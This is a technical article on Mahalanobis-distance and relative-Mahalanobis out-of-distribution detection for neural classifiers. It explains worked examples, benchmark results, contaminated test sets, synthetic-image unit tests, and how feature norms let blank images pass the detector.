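In the earlier example, class A has mean (3, 0), class B has mean (−3, 0), and C is the identity matrix. The spread of the means adds 9 to the variance of the first feature and nothing to that of the second, so C₀ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal.

| Point | Distance to nearest class | Distance to background | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), the mean of A | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
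| (3, 10), far from both classes | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), midway between them | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The far point, (3, 10), gets the same RMD as the center of class A, (3, 0), and a lower one than about three quarters of A's members. So would the point (3, 1,000). With the RMD threshold set at about 2.8 to accept 95% of ID inputs, the detector accepts (3, 0) and (3, 10) and rejects (0, 0).

MD accepts inputs in two discs of radius 2.4 around the class means. RMD accepts inputs in two endless vertical strips, one with the first feature between about 1.3 and 5.4 and the other its mirror image. RMD still rejects inputs too far out along the first feature. The point (30, 0) has an RMD of 639, although a softmax would be almost certain that it belongs to class A.

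In two dimensions MD rejects both strange points, so it looks like the better detector. If we add 500 features that have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, the strange inputs can keep their first two features and be typical in the other 500. ID distances then average 502, and the 95% limit rises to about 555.

| First two features | Accepted by MD | Accepted by RMD |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of a training class | 95% | 95% |
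| (0, 0) | about 92% | 0% |
| (3, 10) | about 7% | 100% |

An input between the classes adds only 9 to a total that already varies by about 32 from one input to the next, so it is hard to detect with MD. In RMD the contributions of the 500 features cancel, which makes the 9 easy to detect. RMD also detects an input that lies exactly at the overall mean in all 502 features, whereas MD gives it a distance of only 9 and so scores it as strongly in-distribution.

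A simulation by Ren and colleagues resembles the favourable case. It had two classes and 1,024 independent features, of which only the first differed between the classes. They placed the OOD points 8 standard deviations beyond the class means along that feature. MD reached an AUROC of 83.13% and RMD reached 100%. If the OOD points had instead been typical in the first feature and 8 standard deviations from the mean in any other, MD would still have scored about 83%, but RMD would have done no better than chance.

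### Does the loss show up on real images?

Whether subtracting the background distance helps depends on how well that distance detects out-of-distribution inputs by itself. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues found that it had an AUROC of only 52.88%. It is almost pure noise there, and MD contains much of the same noise, so subtracting it helps. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the background distance did as well as MD. Subtracting it ought to make detection worse in that case, but they did not test the score after subtraction.

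The available benchmark averages show no such harm. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) compared the two scores on OpenOOD, using a ResNet for CIFAR and an image transformer for ImageNet-1K.

| Training data | Near-OOD, MD | Near-OOD, RMD | Far-OOD, MD | Far-OOD, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.41% | 89.83% | 90.15% | 92.42% |
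| CIFAR-100 | 58.86% | 80.17% | 69.29% | 82.97% |
| ImageNet-1K | 78.97% | 80.03% | 92.57% | 92.59% |

RMD did better in every comparison, though by a negligible 0.02 points on far-OOD images for ImageNet. Most far-OOD images in these sets presumably deviate both along directions that separate the classes and along directions that do not. The calculation shows that RMD cannot detect inputs that deviate only along the latter, but it does not show how common such inputs are. An average over several datasets can also hide a kind of image that the detector nearly always accepts.

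A low-variance direction can still separate the classes. Janiak and colleagues found that one transformer, pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection, detected OOD images best with its low-variance directions, yet RMD improved considerably on MD for the same model. A low-variance direction still contributes to RMD after the subtraction if the class means differ along it by more than the members of each class do.

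A detector can also measure both kinds of deviation. *WDiscOOD* (2023) splits the rescaled features into a class-separating part and a residual part. It uses the distance to the nearest class mean in the first part and to a centre shared by all classes in the second. In the example, this would flag both (0, 0) and (3, 10). But the 500 uninformative features would be in the residual part, where a small deviation could still go undetected.

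### Is low density the right criterion?

MD rejects inputs whose features have low density under the training classes. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that low density is the wrong criterion for deciding which of two distributions an input came from. Suppose the ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow one with the same mean and a much smaller variance. The OOD points cluster where the ID density is highest, so on average they have higher density under the ID distribution than the ID points do. Even a perfect density model would make this error, so better training cannot remove it.

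They recommend the ratio of the two densities instead. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all tests that reject a given share of ID inputs, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest OOD inputs. The ratio therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC. But computing it requires the density of the OOD data, which is normally unknown, so a method has to use a substitute.

On this view, plain density is also a ratio, one whose stand-in has the same density everywhere. MD roughly corresponds to using this uniform stand-in in feature space. Under MD, (3, 10) is strong evidence of an OOD input because a uniform distribution would produce that point far more often than the training classes would. RMD's stand-in is the background Gaussian, which is fitted to the training data, and (3, 10) is just as improbable under it as under class A.

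Linderman and colleagues give that background a more concrete meaning using a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model that always assigns some probability to a new class. The model assumes that the new class's mean comes from the same Gaussian population as the known class means, and that its members spread around their mean in the same way as those of the known classes. They prove that, under certain conditions, RMD closely tracks the log-odds that an input belongs to a known class rather than a new one.

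One condition is that the class means spread much more widely than the members of a class in every direction. This cannot hold for CIFAR, because it has fewer classes than the network has features. The CIFAR tests, however, set the population's covariance to that of the class means. A point from a new class then has covariance B + C, which equals C₀, the covariance of RMD's background Gaussian. The resulting detector matched RMD to within 0.01 AUROC points.

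RMD therefore has a specific alternative hypothesis, that the input belongs to a new class of the same general kind as the known ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this might be a photograph of a bus. Under that hypothesis, a new class does not differ from the known classes in directions where they do not differ from each other, so a deviation in those directions is not evidence either way. A black square or a page of static may fit neither hypothesis, in which case the likelihood ratio is little help in judging the input.

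### The case against feature-based detection

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest criticism. Feature-based detectors test whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, but users want to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. The paper argues that no minor change to the score can fix this mismatch, because training a classifier only on ID classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

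One source of error is that the network can give OOD and ID inputs nearly the same features. In one experiment, a ResNet learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

The other source is irrelevant features, the problem that RMD addresses. For four ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues used the OOD images themselves to choose how many principal components to keep, which raised MD's AUROC by more than ten points on average. The best components depended on the OOD set. With one small transformer, the 32 components that helped most on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1K, worsened detection of textures and plants. On ImageNet-OOD, RMD improved on MD for the ResNets, but for the transformers it barely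 helped or did worse.

Li and colleagues also show that a better density model can be a worse detector. In their one-dimensional example, ID data have mean 0, OOD data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. The correct ID density gives an AUROC of about 86%. A model wrongly centred far to the left gives 92%, because it ranks every point by how far right it lies. They found a similar effect with the features of a ResNet trained on ImageNet. As they moved MD's shared covariance towards the identity matrix, the model fitted the ID data less and less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

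### What defenders can reply

Some of the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible may be reducible. They measure it by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and treating its AUROC as the best that any feature-based method could achieve. But a linear classifier can do worse than a distance-based score. In the two-class example, a round cloud of OOD points centred on (0, 0) lies between two equal ID clusters. By symmetry, every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 50%, whereas MD on the first two features separates the cloud well. Real features may rarely look like this, but the linear classifier's AUROC is still only an estimate of the best achievable.

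The objection about overlapping features is harder to answer, because if a network gives dogs and cats the same features, no distance can separate them, and the only remedy is a different network. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but they find that it helps slowly. Even a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data still has more than 5% error from overlapping features on ImageNet-OOD. Training methods that reshape the features try to reduce the overlap more directly.

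Bad test sets can explain some apparent failures, but probably not these. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector that applies a Mahalanobis distance to the network's responses to small internal changes. Its AUROC on a document benchmark was 32.6%, which Balachandran traced to an OOD class that the network had been trained on. After Balachandran removed the class and retrained, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%, and that of plain MD on the features rose from 55.5% to 93.7%. However, an audit of 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only one, and Balachandran attributes that result to the pair's intrinsic difficulty, not to a leak. Even on clean data, a classifier trained with OOD labels outperformed every detector trained without them, much as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

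Li and colleagues end by calling for methods for estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Linderman and colleagues had proposed such an estimate a few months earlier. It depends on an assumption about new classes, but any estimate of this probability has to assume something about the OOD data. Training a classifier with an extra "anything else" class also requires such an assumption. It works only if the examples in that class resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic for many applications.

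Density is also still a sensible criterion for the narrower task of detecting outliers. Zhang and Wischik call it entirely reasonable for this task, which is to decide whether an input would be surprising under the ID distribution, without considering a second distribution. Refusing to classify a black square is arguably outlier detection. This defence supports MD more than RMD, since an outlier test should reject (3, 10) whatever its probability under the background. It also depends on the network giving the black square unusual features.

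## How often do Mahalanobis detectors accept far-OOD inputs?

A Mahalanobis detector may accept almost no far-OOD inputs or almost all of them, depending on the network and the kind of input. Ren and colleagues described Mahalanobis distance as highly effective on far-OOD data, which is true for some networks. With other networks, the detector accepts every plain black image in a test, or more than 90% of photographs of unfamiliar plants.

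### Results on ImageNet

Kim and Yoon give recent figures for plain MD, without the repairs that later work added, on the three far-OOD sets that OpenOOD v1.5 pairs with ImageNet-1K. The table shows FPR95 averaged over a ResNet-50 and two image transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B.

| Detector | iNaturalist (plants) | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.71% | 61.60% | 61.97% |
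| Energy score | 63.69% | 56.63% | 66.30% |
| Nearest neighbour | 56.87% | 36.90% | 57.08% |
| ViM | 39.41% | 34.97% | 45.38% |
| MD | 47.86% | 51.38% | 56.27% |

MD accepted about half of the far-OOD images. It did better than both output-based scores on all three sets, but beat maximum softmax probability by only 4 to 10 points. The nearest-neighbour score did much better than MD on textures and somewhat worse on plants. ViM was the best of the five scores on all three sets.

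These averages make MD look like a mediocre but steady detector. The results for the separate networks are very different.

| Network | Plants, MD | Plants, softmax | Textures, MD | Textures, softmax | OpenImage-O, MD | OpenImage-O, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.81% | 52.73% | 45.08% | 63.93% | 88.10% | 63.61% |
| Swin-B | 31.21% | 50.79% | 58.80% | 63.33% | 40.91% | 62.34% |
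| ViT-B | 18.56% | 51.61% | 50.27% | 57.52% | 39.80% | 59.96% |

On the plants, the softmax baseline's result hardly changes between networks, while MD's ranges from 19% to 94%. With the ResNet-50, MD is barely better than random scores at this threshold. But of the three networks, the ResNet-50 gave MD its best result on textures, so it isn't simply a bad network for distance-based detection.

Kim and Yoon add 0.001 to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix before inverting it, to keep the inverse stable. This limits the weight of the lowest-variance directions, which Kamoi and Kobayashi found useful for detecting house numbers. Another implementation could therefore give somewhat different figures for the same network.

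### Handwritten digits and a CIFAR-10 classifier

The clearest failure in Kim and Yoon's results is on MNIST, one of the oldest far-OOD tests. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, MD accepted 98.39% of the MNIST handwritten digits as in-distribution, even though they look nothing like photographs of airplanes or trucks.

| OOD set | MD | Maximum softmax probability | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
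| MNIST (digits) | 98.39% | 16.08% | 23.52% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 64.62% | 58.41% | 50.99% |
| Textures | 44.61% | 58.76% | 47.68% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.36% | 55.26% | 48.07% |
| Average of the two near-OOD sets | 64.0% | 59.8% | 52.1% |

MD's FPR95 averaged 67.7% over the four far-OOD sets, slightly higher than its near-OOD average because of its results on the digits. ViM, which also detects unusual features, did almost as badly on the digits, accepting 97.36% of them, while the energy score accepted only 3.06%.

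MD had a respectable AUROC of 86.57% on the digits despite its high FPR95, because the digits' scores lie in a narrow range near the bottom of the ID scores. On average, a digit scores higher than only about 13% of ID images, but the threshold rejects just the lowest 5%, and nearly all the digits are above it. The AUROC implies that a threshold rejecting 27% of ID images would also reject at least half the digits, but that is too many ordinary inputs for most systems to refuse. A paper that reported only AUROC would not show that the detector accepts nearly all the digits.

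With CIFAR-100 as the training data, MD failed more broadly, accepting between 73% and 96% of the images in each far-OOD set. Maximum softmax probability also did badly, accepting 79% to 89%, so the poor results are partly due to the difficulty of the task. MD was still worse on three of the four sets.

### Are the test sets really OOD?

A high FPR95 can also come from a faulty test set. If an "OOD" photograph shows an object from a training class, a detector is right to accept it, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of 12 test sets used with ImageNet-1K, leaving out unclear cases. The table gives the share of images in eight of these sets that contained an ImageNet-1K object.

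| Test set | Images showing a training class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the errors affect whole categories. The Places set includes hayfields and cornfields, although hay and corn are ImageNet-1K classes, and the largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly coincides with the class "mushroom". Other errors affect single images, such as a "striped" texture image that shows a zebra, and filtering by label cannot catch these.

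Contamination limits how well a good detector can score. A detector that rejects every truly OOD image in Places and accepts the usual 95% of the images that show a training class would have a reported FPR95 of about 57%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, for one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the supposed false positives contained a training class.

The errors also penalise better models more. In one example, a photograph of a flying fox has oranges, which are a training class, in the background. A ViT recognises the oranges confidently enough that the detector accepts the image. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicts a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector rejects the image. The benchmark counts the rejection as correct and the acceptance as an error.

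Contaminated images raised MD's FPR95 more than the softmax baseline's, at least with the ViT that Bitterwolf and colleagues used. Removing them from Species lowered MD's FPR95 by 33.2 points and the baseline's by 25.6. On Places, the reductions were 26.3 and 19.6 points. Some older results therefore make MD look worse than it is, both in absolute terms and relative to the baseline.

But contamination cannot explain Kim and Yoon's worst ImageNet result, because MD with the ResNet-50 accepted 94% of the iNaturalist plants and only about 2.5% of them show a training class. Contamination is also low in OpenImage-O. It could matter more for textures, but ViM accepted only 9.67% of that set with the same ResNet-50, so a detector can still reject most of it.

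### Seventeen tests that should be easy

Contamination cannot affect the 17 kinds of synthetic image supplied with NINCO, because they contain no objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 400 examples of each and call them OOD unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. The images fall into a few groups:

- **Plain colours:** black, white, a random shade of grey, or any random colour.
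- **Stripes:** horizontal or vertical stripes in random colours, and two kinds of image made of three stripes.
- **Pixel noise:** random pixel values drawn in three different ways, and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled.
- **Blurred noise:** random patterns smoothed into soft patches of colour, in several versions.

A detector fails a test if its FPR95 exceeds 10%, and a good detector should fail none. Bitterwolf and colleagues keep these results out of their averages, because a 20% error on plain colours would be serious but would hardly change a mean over many kinds of photograph. Images like those in the tests can occur in practice, for example when a camera breaks or something covers the lens.

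MD, RMD and ViM each failed several of the tests on at least 21 of the 26 ImageNet classifiers tested. The table shows the share of images accepted in six of the tests for three of these classifiers. Two are versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and the third is a ViT. "Pretrained" means the network was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

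| Network and detector | Black | White | Grey | Random colour | Horizontal stripes | Black-or-white noise in each colour channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ViT, MD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, MD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% | 42.5% |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, softmax | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt without pretraining, MD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
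| ConvNeXt without pretraining, softmax | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.5% | 0% |

The same formula gave perfect results with the ViT and accepted nearly everything with one of the ConvNeXts. Small differences between inputs also had a large effect. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, MD accepted blank images in every shade of grey but rejected 97% of those in a random colour. Someone who tested only the coloured images would have concluded that the detector handles blank images well.

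The black and white results are less informative than those for random colours, stripes or noise, where the images vary. Once resized for the network, the 400 black images are practically the same input, so the result is bound to be close to 0% or 100%. If the detector accepts them all, that amounts to one failure rather than 400 independent ones.

The ConvNeXt results also show that the features contained enough information to reject these images. A cosine score, which uses the same features as MD but considers only their angle to the class means, accepted none of the black, white or grey images for either ConvNeXt. Across all 26 networks, the cosine score failed several tests on only seven, which suggests that the length of the feature vectors is part of the problem.

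### Which networks pass?

A network's MD detector can fail the tests even when the network has high accuracy or the detector does well on natural photographs. The next table gives results for six of the networks. BiT is a variant of ResNet, DeiT III is a vision transformer with a different training recipe, and JFT-300M is a collection of 300 million images. The NINCO columns show the mean FPR95 over NINCO's 64 classes of photographs.

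| Network and pretraining data | ImageNet accuracy | Unit tests failed, MD | Unit tests failed, softmax | NINCO, MD | NINCO, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 0 | 0 | 27.5% | 51.9% |
| BiT, ImageNet-21K | 82.3% | 0 | 11 | 50.0% | 67.8% |
| BiT, none | 78.0% | 0 | 8 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21K | 86.3% | 4 | 1 | 49.6% | 47.2% |
| DeiT III, none | 85.1% | 14 | 3 | 64.0% | 67.3% |
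| EfficientNet-B7, JFT-300M | 86.8% | 15 | 0 | 87.4% | 63.2% |

With MD, the most accurate network in the table, the EfficientNet, failed 15 of the 17 synthetic-image tests, while the least accurate, the BiT without pretraining, passed them all. But that BiT accepted 83.5% of the NINCO photographs, so a detector can pass all these tests and still accept most photographs of unfamiliar objects.

The softmax baseline isn't a safe alternative for every network. With the pretrained BiT, it accepted 81% of images made by shuffling a photograph's pixels and 93% of those that were shuffled and then blurred. MD accepted no images of either kind. On these two BiT networks, MD is much better than the softmax baseline at detecting gross anomalies, the opposite of the result for ConvNeXt.

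Pretraining often reduces the number of failures, but the kind of pretraining matters. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider MD, RMD and ViM trustworthy on the unit tests only with the ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the BiT networks and one pretrained EfficientNetV2. Even so, ViM accepted every white image with one of those ViTs. Four other ViTs started from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They were among the most accurate classifiers in the study, but MD failed many of the tests with them.

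### Failures on real objects

Some of the networks that fail on blank or synthetic pictures also fail on photographs of objects that have little in common with any training class, so a simple check for uniform images would not catch every failure. The table compares MD and maximum softmax probability on four NINCO classes, using the pretrained ConvNeXt and ViT.

| NINCO class | ConvNeXt, MD | ConvNeXt, softmax | ViT, MD | ViT, softmax |
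|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramophone | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | 7.1% |
| Shuttlecock | 83.6% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 58.2% |
| Fire extinguisher | 73.6% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Cupcakes | 11.2% | 81.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

With the ConvNeXt, MD accepted most of the gramophones, but the softmax baseline rejected all of them because the classifier's confidence was so low. With the ViT, MD rejected every gramophone. With the ConvNeXt, MD rejected most of the cupcakes, while the baseline accepted most of them.

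With the ConvNeXt, the two detectors had almost the same mean FPR95 over all 64 classes, 49.6% for MD and 47.2% for softmax, but they failed on different classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend that papers report results for each class as well as the mean.

With the ViT, MD accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which resemble sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which resemble bagels. A hurried person might also make these near-OOD errors, but few people would make the ConvNeXt's errors on gramophones.

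### RMD on the same tests

RMD was more reliable than MD on natural photographs. Its mean FPR95 on NINCO was lower than the softmax baseline's for 22 of the 26 networks, compared with 15 for MD. Bitterwolf and colleagues call RMD's good results somewhat surprising, given how poorly it did on the unit tests.

In some cases the subtraction caused the failure. With a ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K, MD rejected all the black images and all the white images, while RMD accepted them all. RMD failed ten of the tests with this network, and MD failed only four. With the pretrained EfficientNetV2, MD also rejected every white image and RMD accepted every one.

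These results are consistent with the earlier calculation of which deviations the subtraction cancels, but they do not prove that this cancellation is the cause, because Bitterwolf and colleagues did not measure which directions the black and white images deviated in. RMD is not always worse than MD. With a Swin transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, RMD failed nine tests and MD failed 13. But the OpenOOD averages in the previous section, where RMD was never worse than MD, leave out a kind of input on which RMD can be much worse.

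### Evidence from X-rays, text and brain recordings

Outside natural images, distant inputs are often ordinary-looking data with a technical fault or an unfamiliar object. The 2023 paper *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* studied this with medical images. When artificial marks were added to the images, the best layer for computing MD depended on the kind of mark. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays without medical devices were then tested on X-rays showing pacemakers, and on patients of a sex absent from the training data. Both sets of experiments supported the conclusion that no single layer or combination of layers is best for every anomaly.

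This is a problem for the version of MD now commonly used, which uses only the features just before the logits. Good results on one kind of fault don't show that the detector will catch another. The paper suggests running separate detectors at several depths of the network, instead of merging the layers' scores into one, as the 2018 method did.

MD did well on CLINC with a fine-tuned BERT, but this tested only near-OOD text, since the unfamiliar requests were still ordinary sentences addressed to an assistant. A far-OOD test might use random characters or another language.

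Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, studied electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. They trained classifiers on two clinical datasets, each with more than 1,000 participants. One task was telling normal recordings from abnormal ones, and the other was telling healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

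To make OOD inputs, they altered the test recordings in five ways that imitate real mistakes:

| Alteration | Original recording | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate | 100 Hz | 125, 150 or 200 Hz |
| Channels in the wrong order | 19 channels in a fixed order | 10%, 50% or 100% of channels shuffled |
| Different reference electrodes | average of all channels | three other standard schemes |
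| Low frequencies removed | below 1 Hz | below 2, 4 or 8 Hz |
| High frequencies removed | above 50 Hz | above 45, 30 or 15 Hz |

Each altered recording is paired with its original, so any difference in score must come from the alteration. The alteration doesn't change the patient's diagnosis, so the altered recordings would count as ID under the rule that Zhang and colleagues apply to blurred photographs. Bomatter and Gouk count them as OOD because they want a detector to protect against model failure, whatever kind of change causes it.

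Four scores computed from the classifier, including maximum softmax probability, the energy score and ODIN, largely failed to detect the altered recordings. Scores from a separate generative model, which learned the distribution of the recordings without labels, did considerably better and improved as the alterations became more severe.

None of these four scores measures a distance in feature space, so the result is only indirect evidence about MD. But MD also relies on what a classifier has learned, and training a classifier only to separate normal from abnormal recordings does little to make it represent the sampling rate or channel order.

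Bomatter and Gouk also found that the classifier-based scores still helped predict when the diagnosis would be wrong. Many errors occur on difficult but ordinary recordings, which often receive low scores. A detector can therefore improve the reliability of a clinical system while missing most of the technical faults it was meant to catch.

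## Why do distant inputs land close to the training classes?

A Mahalanobis detector can accept an out-of-distribution input with unusual features if those features are still a small distance from the fitted Gaussians. A better score may then be enough to fix the error. But if the network gives the input almost the same features as a training class, no score computed from those features can reject it.

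Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. It explains the failure on dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the training cats. It does not explain why MD accepted the black images with the two ConvNeXts, because a cosine score rejected all of them using the same features. Müller and Hein traced this second kind of failure to the feature norm, the length of the feature vector.

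### Gaussian features would have nearly constant norms

If the features of a class are Gaussian, their squared norm should stay close to a fixed value: the squared norm of the class mean plus the total variance over all directions. Müller and Hein prove that the probability of missing this value by more than ε is at most V/ε², where

V = ∑ (2λᵢ² + 4mᵢ²λᵢ).

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction i, and mᵢ is the class mean's coordinate along it. Suppose a class has 1,024 features, each with variance 1, and its mean has norm 32. The squared norm then averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of about 78, so about 95% of the class's feature vectors have norms between 43.5 and 47.

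The formula does not guarantee such a narrow range for every Gaussian, because the norms can vary a lot if a few directions hold most of the variance. Müller and Hein therefore also drew artificial features from the Gaussians that MD had fitted to SwinV2-B's training features. The norms of the artificial features stayed close to their class averages, while those of the real training features varied far more, both between and within classes, and some were extremely large.

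SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, but with this model MD wrongly accepts 58.2% of NINCO images. With a ViT that classifies 84.5% correctly, MD accepts only 31.3%, and the ViT's norms behave roughly as the Gaussian model predicts. The ViT was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization.

The architecture does not make the norms regular. Müller and Hein compared four ViTs with the same architecture, and only the augreg model had norms that varied little. Another of the four, augreg2, started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the learning rate and augmentations used for fine-tuning. It is slightly more accurate than the augreg model, but its norms vary widely and MD accepts 69.8% of the NINCO images.

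### Heavy tails and unequal classes

Irregular norms suggest that the Gaussian model is wrong. Müller and Hein more directly tested the model's two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance.

The Gaussian shape was checked with a quantile plot. The class mean was subtracted from each training feature vector, and the values along a chosen direction were divided by their standard deviation, sorted, and plotted against the values expected from a standard Gaussian. Gaussian data follow a straight diagonal line in this plot. The plots for SwinV2 and DeiT III bent strongly away from the line at the ends, which means that extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian. The plot for the augreg ViT stayed close to the line.

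These plots pool the classes, so they cannot fully distinguish a failure of one assumption from a failure of the other. Suppose every class is Gaussian, but along some direction half of the classes have variance 0.2 and the other half have variance 1.8. The pooled variance is 1, yet about 1.3% of the values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, nearly five times the share in a Gaussian distribution.

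To compare the covariances, Müller and Hein used a variance-deviation score. First rescale the features so that the shared covariance gives variance 1 in every direction. Then take one class and a random direction, subtract 1 from the class's variance along it, and square the result. The score is the average over all directions and classes, and it is zero if every class has the shared covariance. For a single class with covariance Cₖ, it equals

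(2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (d(d + 2)), where A = C^(−1/2) (Cₖ − C) C^(−1/2)

and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

With 1,024 features, the score mainly detects classes whose overall variance is higher or lower than average. A class with 50% more variance than average in every direction scores 0.25. A class with 50% more in half of the directions and 50% less in the rest scores only about 0.0005, because a random direction mixes all of these directions and the increases and decreases cancel.

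SwinV2's score of 0.26 therefore suggests that the overall spread of a class typically differs from the average by about half. But the detector uses one threshold for all classes. For example, half of the images might belong to tight classes, whose members have an average distance of 512, and half to loose classes, with an average of 1,536. A threshold that accepts 95% of all the images would be about 1,620. An input whose closest class is tight could then have three times the usual distance for that class and still be accepted.

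For SwinV2, the ID test images that MD rejected came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, which is consistent with classes having unequal covariances. If every class had the same 5% rejection rate, about 920 classes would have at least one of their 50 test images rejected. Some classes are also harder than others, so unequal covariances may not explain the whole gap.

The table compares the deviation score with MD's results for six networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K. EVA02 is another image transformer.

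| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Variance-deviation score | MD's FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 84.5% | 0.05 | 31.3% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 85.1% | 0.14 | 69.8% |
| EVA02-B | 88.7% | 0.21 | 31.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.6% | 0.23 | 30.3% |
| DeiT III-B | 86.7% | 0.24 | 52.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 0.26 | 58.2% |

The score poorly predicts how well MD works with a network. ConvNeXtV2-B scores almost as high as SwinV2, yet MD works slightly better with ConvNeXtV2-B than with the augreg ViT. Across all 11 networks for which Müller and Hein give a score, the rank correlation between the score and these error rates is below 0.1. Unequal covariances may well harm detection, but other properties of the features evidently matter at least as much.

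More of the evidence for the diagnosis comes from changing the norms. Removing them before fitting the detector, a repair covered in a later section, usually makes the class covariances more alike and improves detection. Linderman and colleagues provide some independent support: their generalizations of RMD, which allow for differences between classes, help most when the classes differ in covariance and have few examples each.

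Feature norms can cause errors even with a more flexible density model. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) replaced the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, and scaling all features to unit length still improved far-OOD detection substantially. The paper gives the example of a perfect picture of a cat that could count as OOD only because its feature norm is unusually high. The density model may correctly assign a low density to that norm, but rejecting the picture is still a mistake for a system that only has to recognise cats.

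### Short feature vectors get small distances

For SwinV2, Müller and Hein plotted each test image's feature norm against its Mahalanobis distance. Images with smaller norms had smaller distances, whether they were in-distribution or out-of-distribution. A ConvNeXt and a ViT based on CLIP showed the same pattern, but the augreg ViT did not.

This correlation could exist even if the norm itself had no effect, so they also changed the norm directly. They multiplied the features of every NINCO image by a number α, which preserved the feature vectors' directions and hence their angles to the class means. They left the ID features and the detector unchanged.

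| Factor α | SwinV2 detector's response to the NINCO images |
|---|---|
| 2 | rejects all of them |
| 1 (unchanged) | accepts 58.2% |
| about 0.5 | accepts all of them |
| 0 | accepts all of them |

Expanding the distance formula shows why the factor has so much influence:

Dₖ(αz) = α² zᵀC⁻¹z − 2α zᵀC⁻¹μₖ + μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ

For large α, the first term dominates and the distance grows with the square of the norm. At α = 0, every image's feature vector is zero and only the last term remains, which is the distance from the zero vector to the class mean. Since the detector accepts the zero vector, at least one class mean must lie within the threshold distance of zero.

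With 1,024 features, the threshold has to allow for ordinary variation in every direction. The zero vector has no such variation, so it differs from the class mean only by the mean itself, and for some classes that difference is smaller than the threshold.

The experiment shows that norm alone can determine whether SwinV2's detector accepts an image, but not that small norms are the usual reason for accepting photographs of unfamiliar objects. Müller and Hein find that many NINCO images have fairly small norms with SwinV2, but across a wider range of networks, NINCO norms tend to be larger than ImageNet norms. For photographs, the unequal spread of the classes and real overlap between features may often matter more than small norms.

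### How a black image passes

The norm gives a much better explanation of the failures on blank and synthetic images. Müller and Hein describe roughly this sequence for a plain black image:

1. The image has no edges, textures or changes of colour.
2. Most of the network's filters respond to such patterns, so they produce only small activations.
3. Small activations in the earlier layers lead to a short final feature vector.
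4. The short vector has a small Mahalanobis distance to at least one class mean.
5. The distance is within the threshold, so the detector accepts the image.

The evidence is stronger for the later steps than for the earlier ones. Müller and Hein measured final feature norms and found that they were fairly small for noise images and similar synthetic inputs in most networks. The rescaling experiment connects small norms to small distances. Müller and Hein did not follow the activations of a black image layer by layer, so it is plausible that a lack of variation leads to small activations, but this has not been tested directly.

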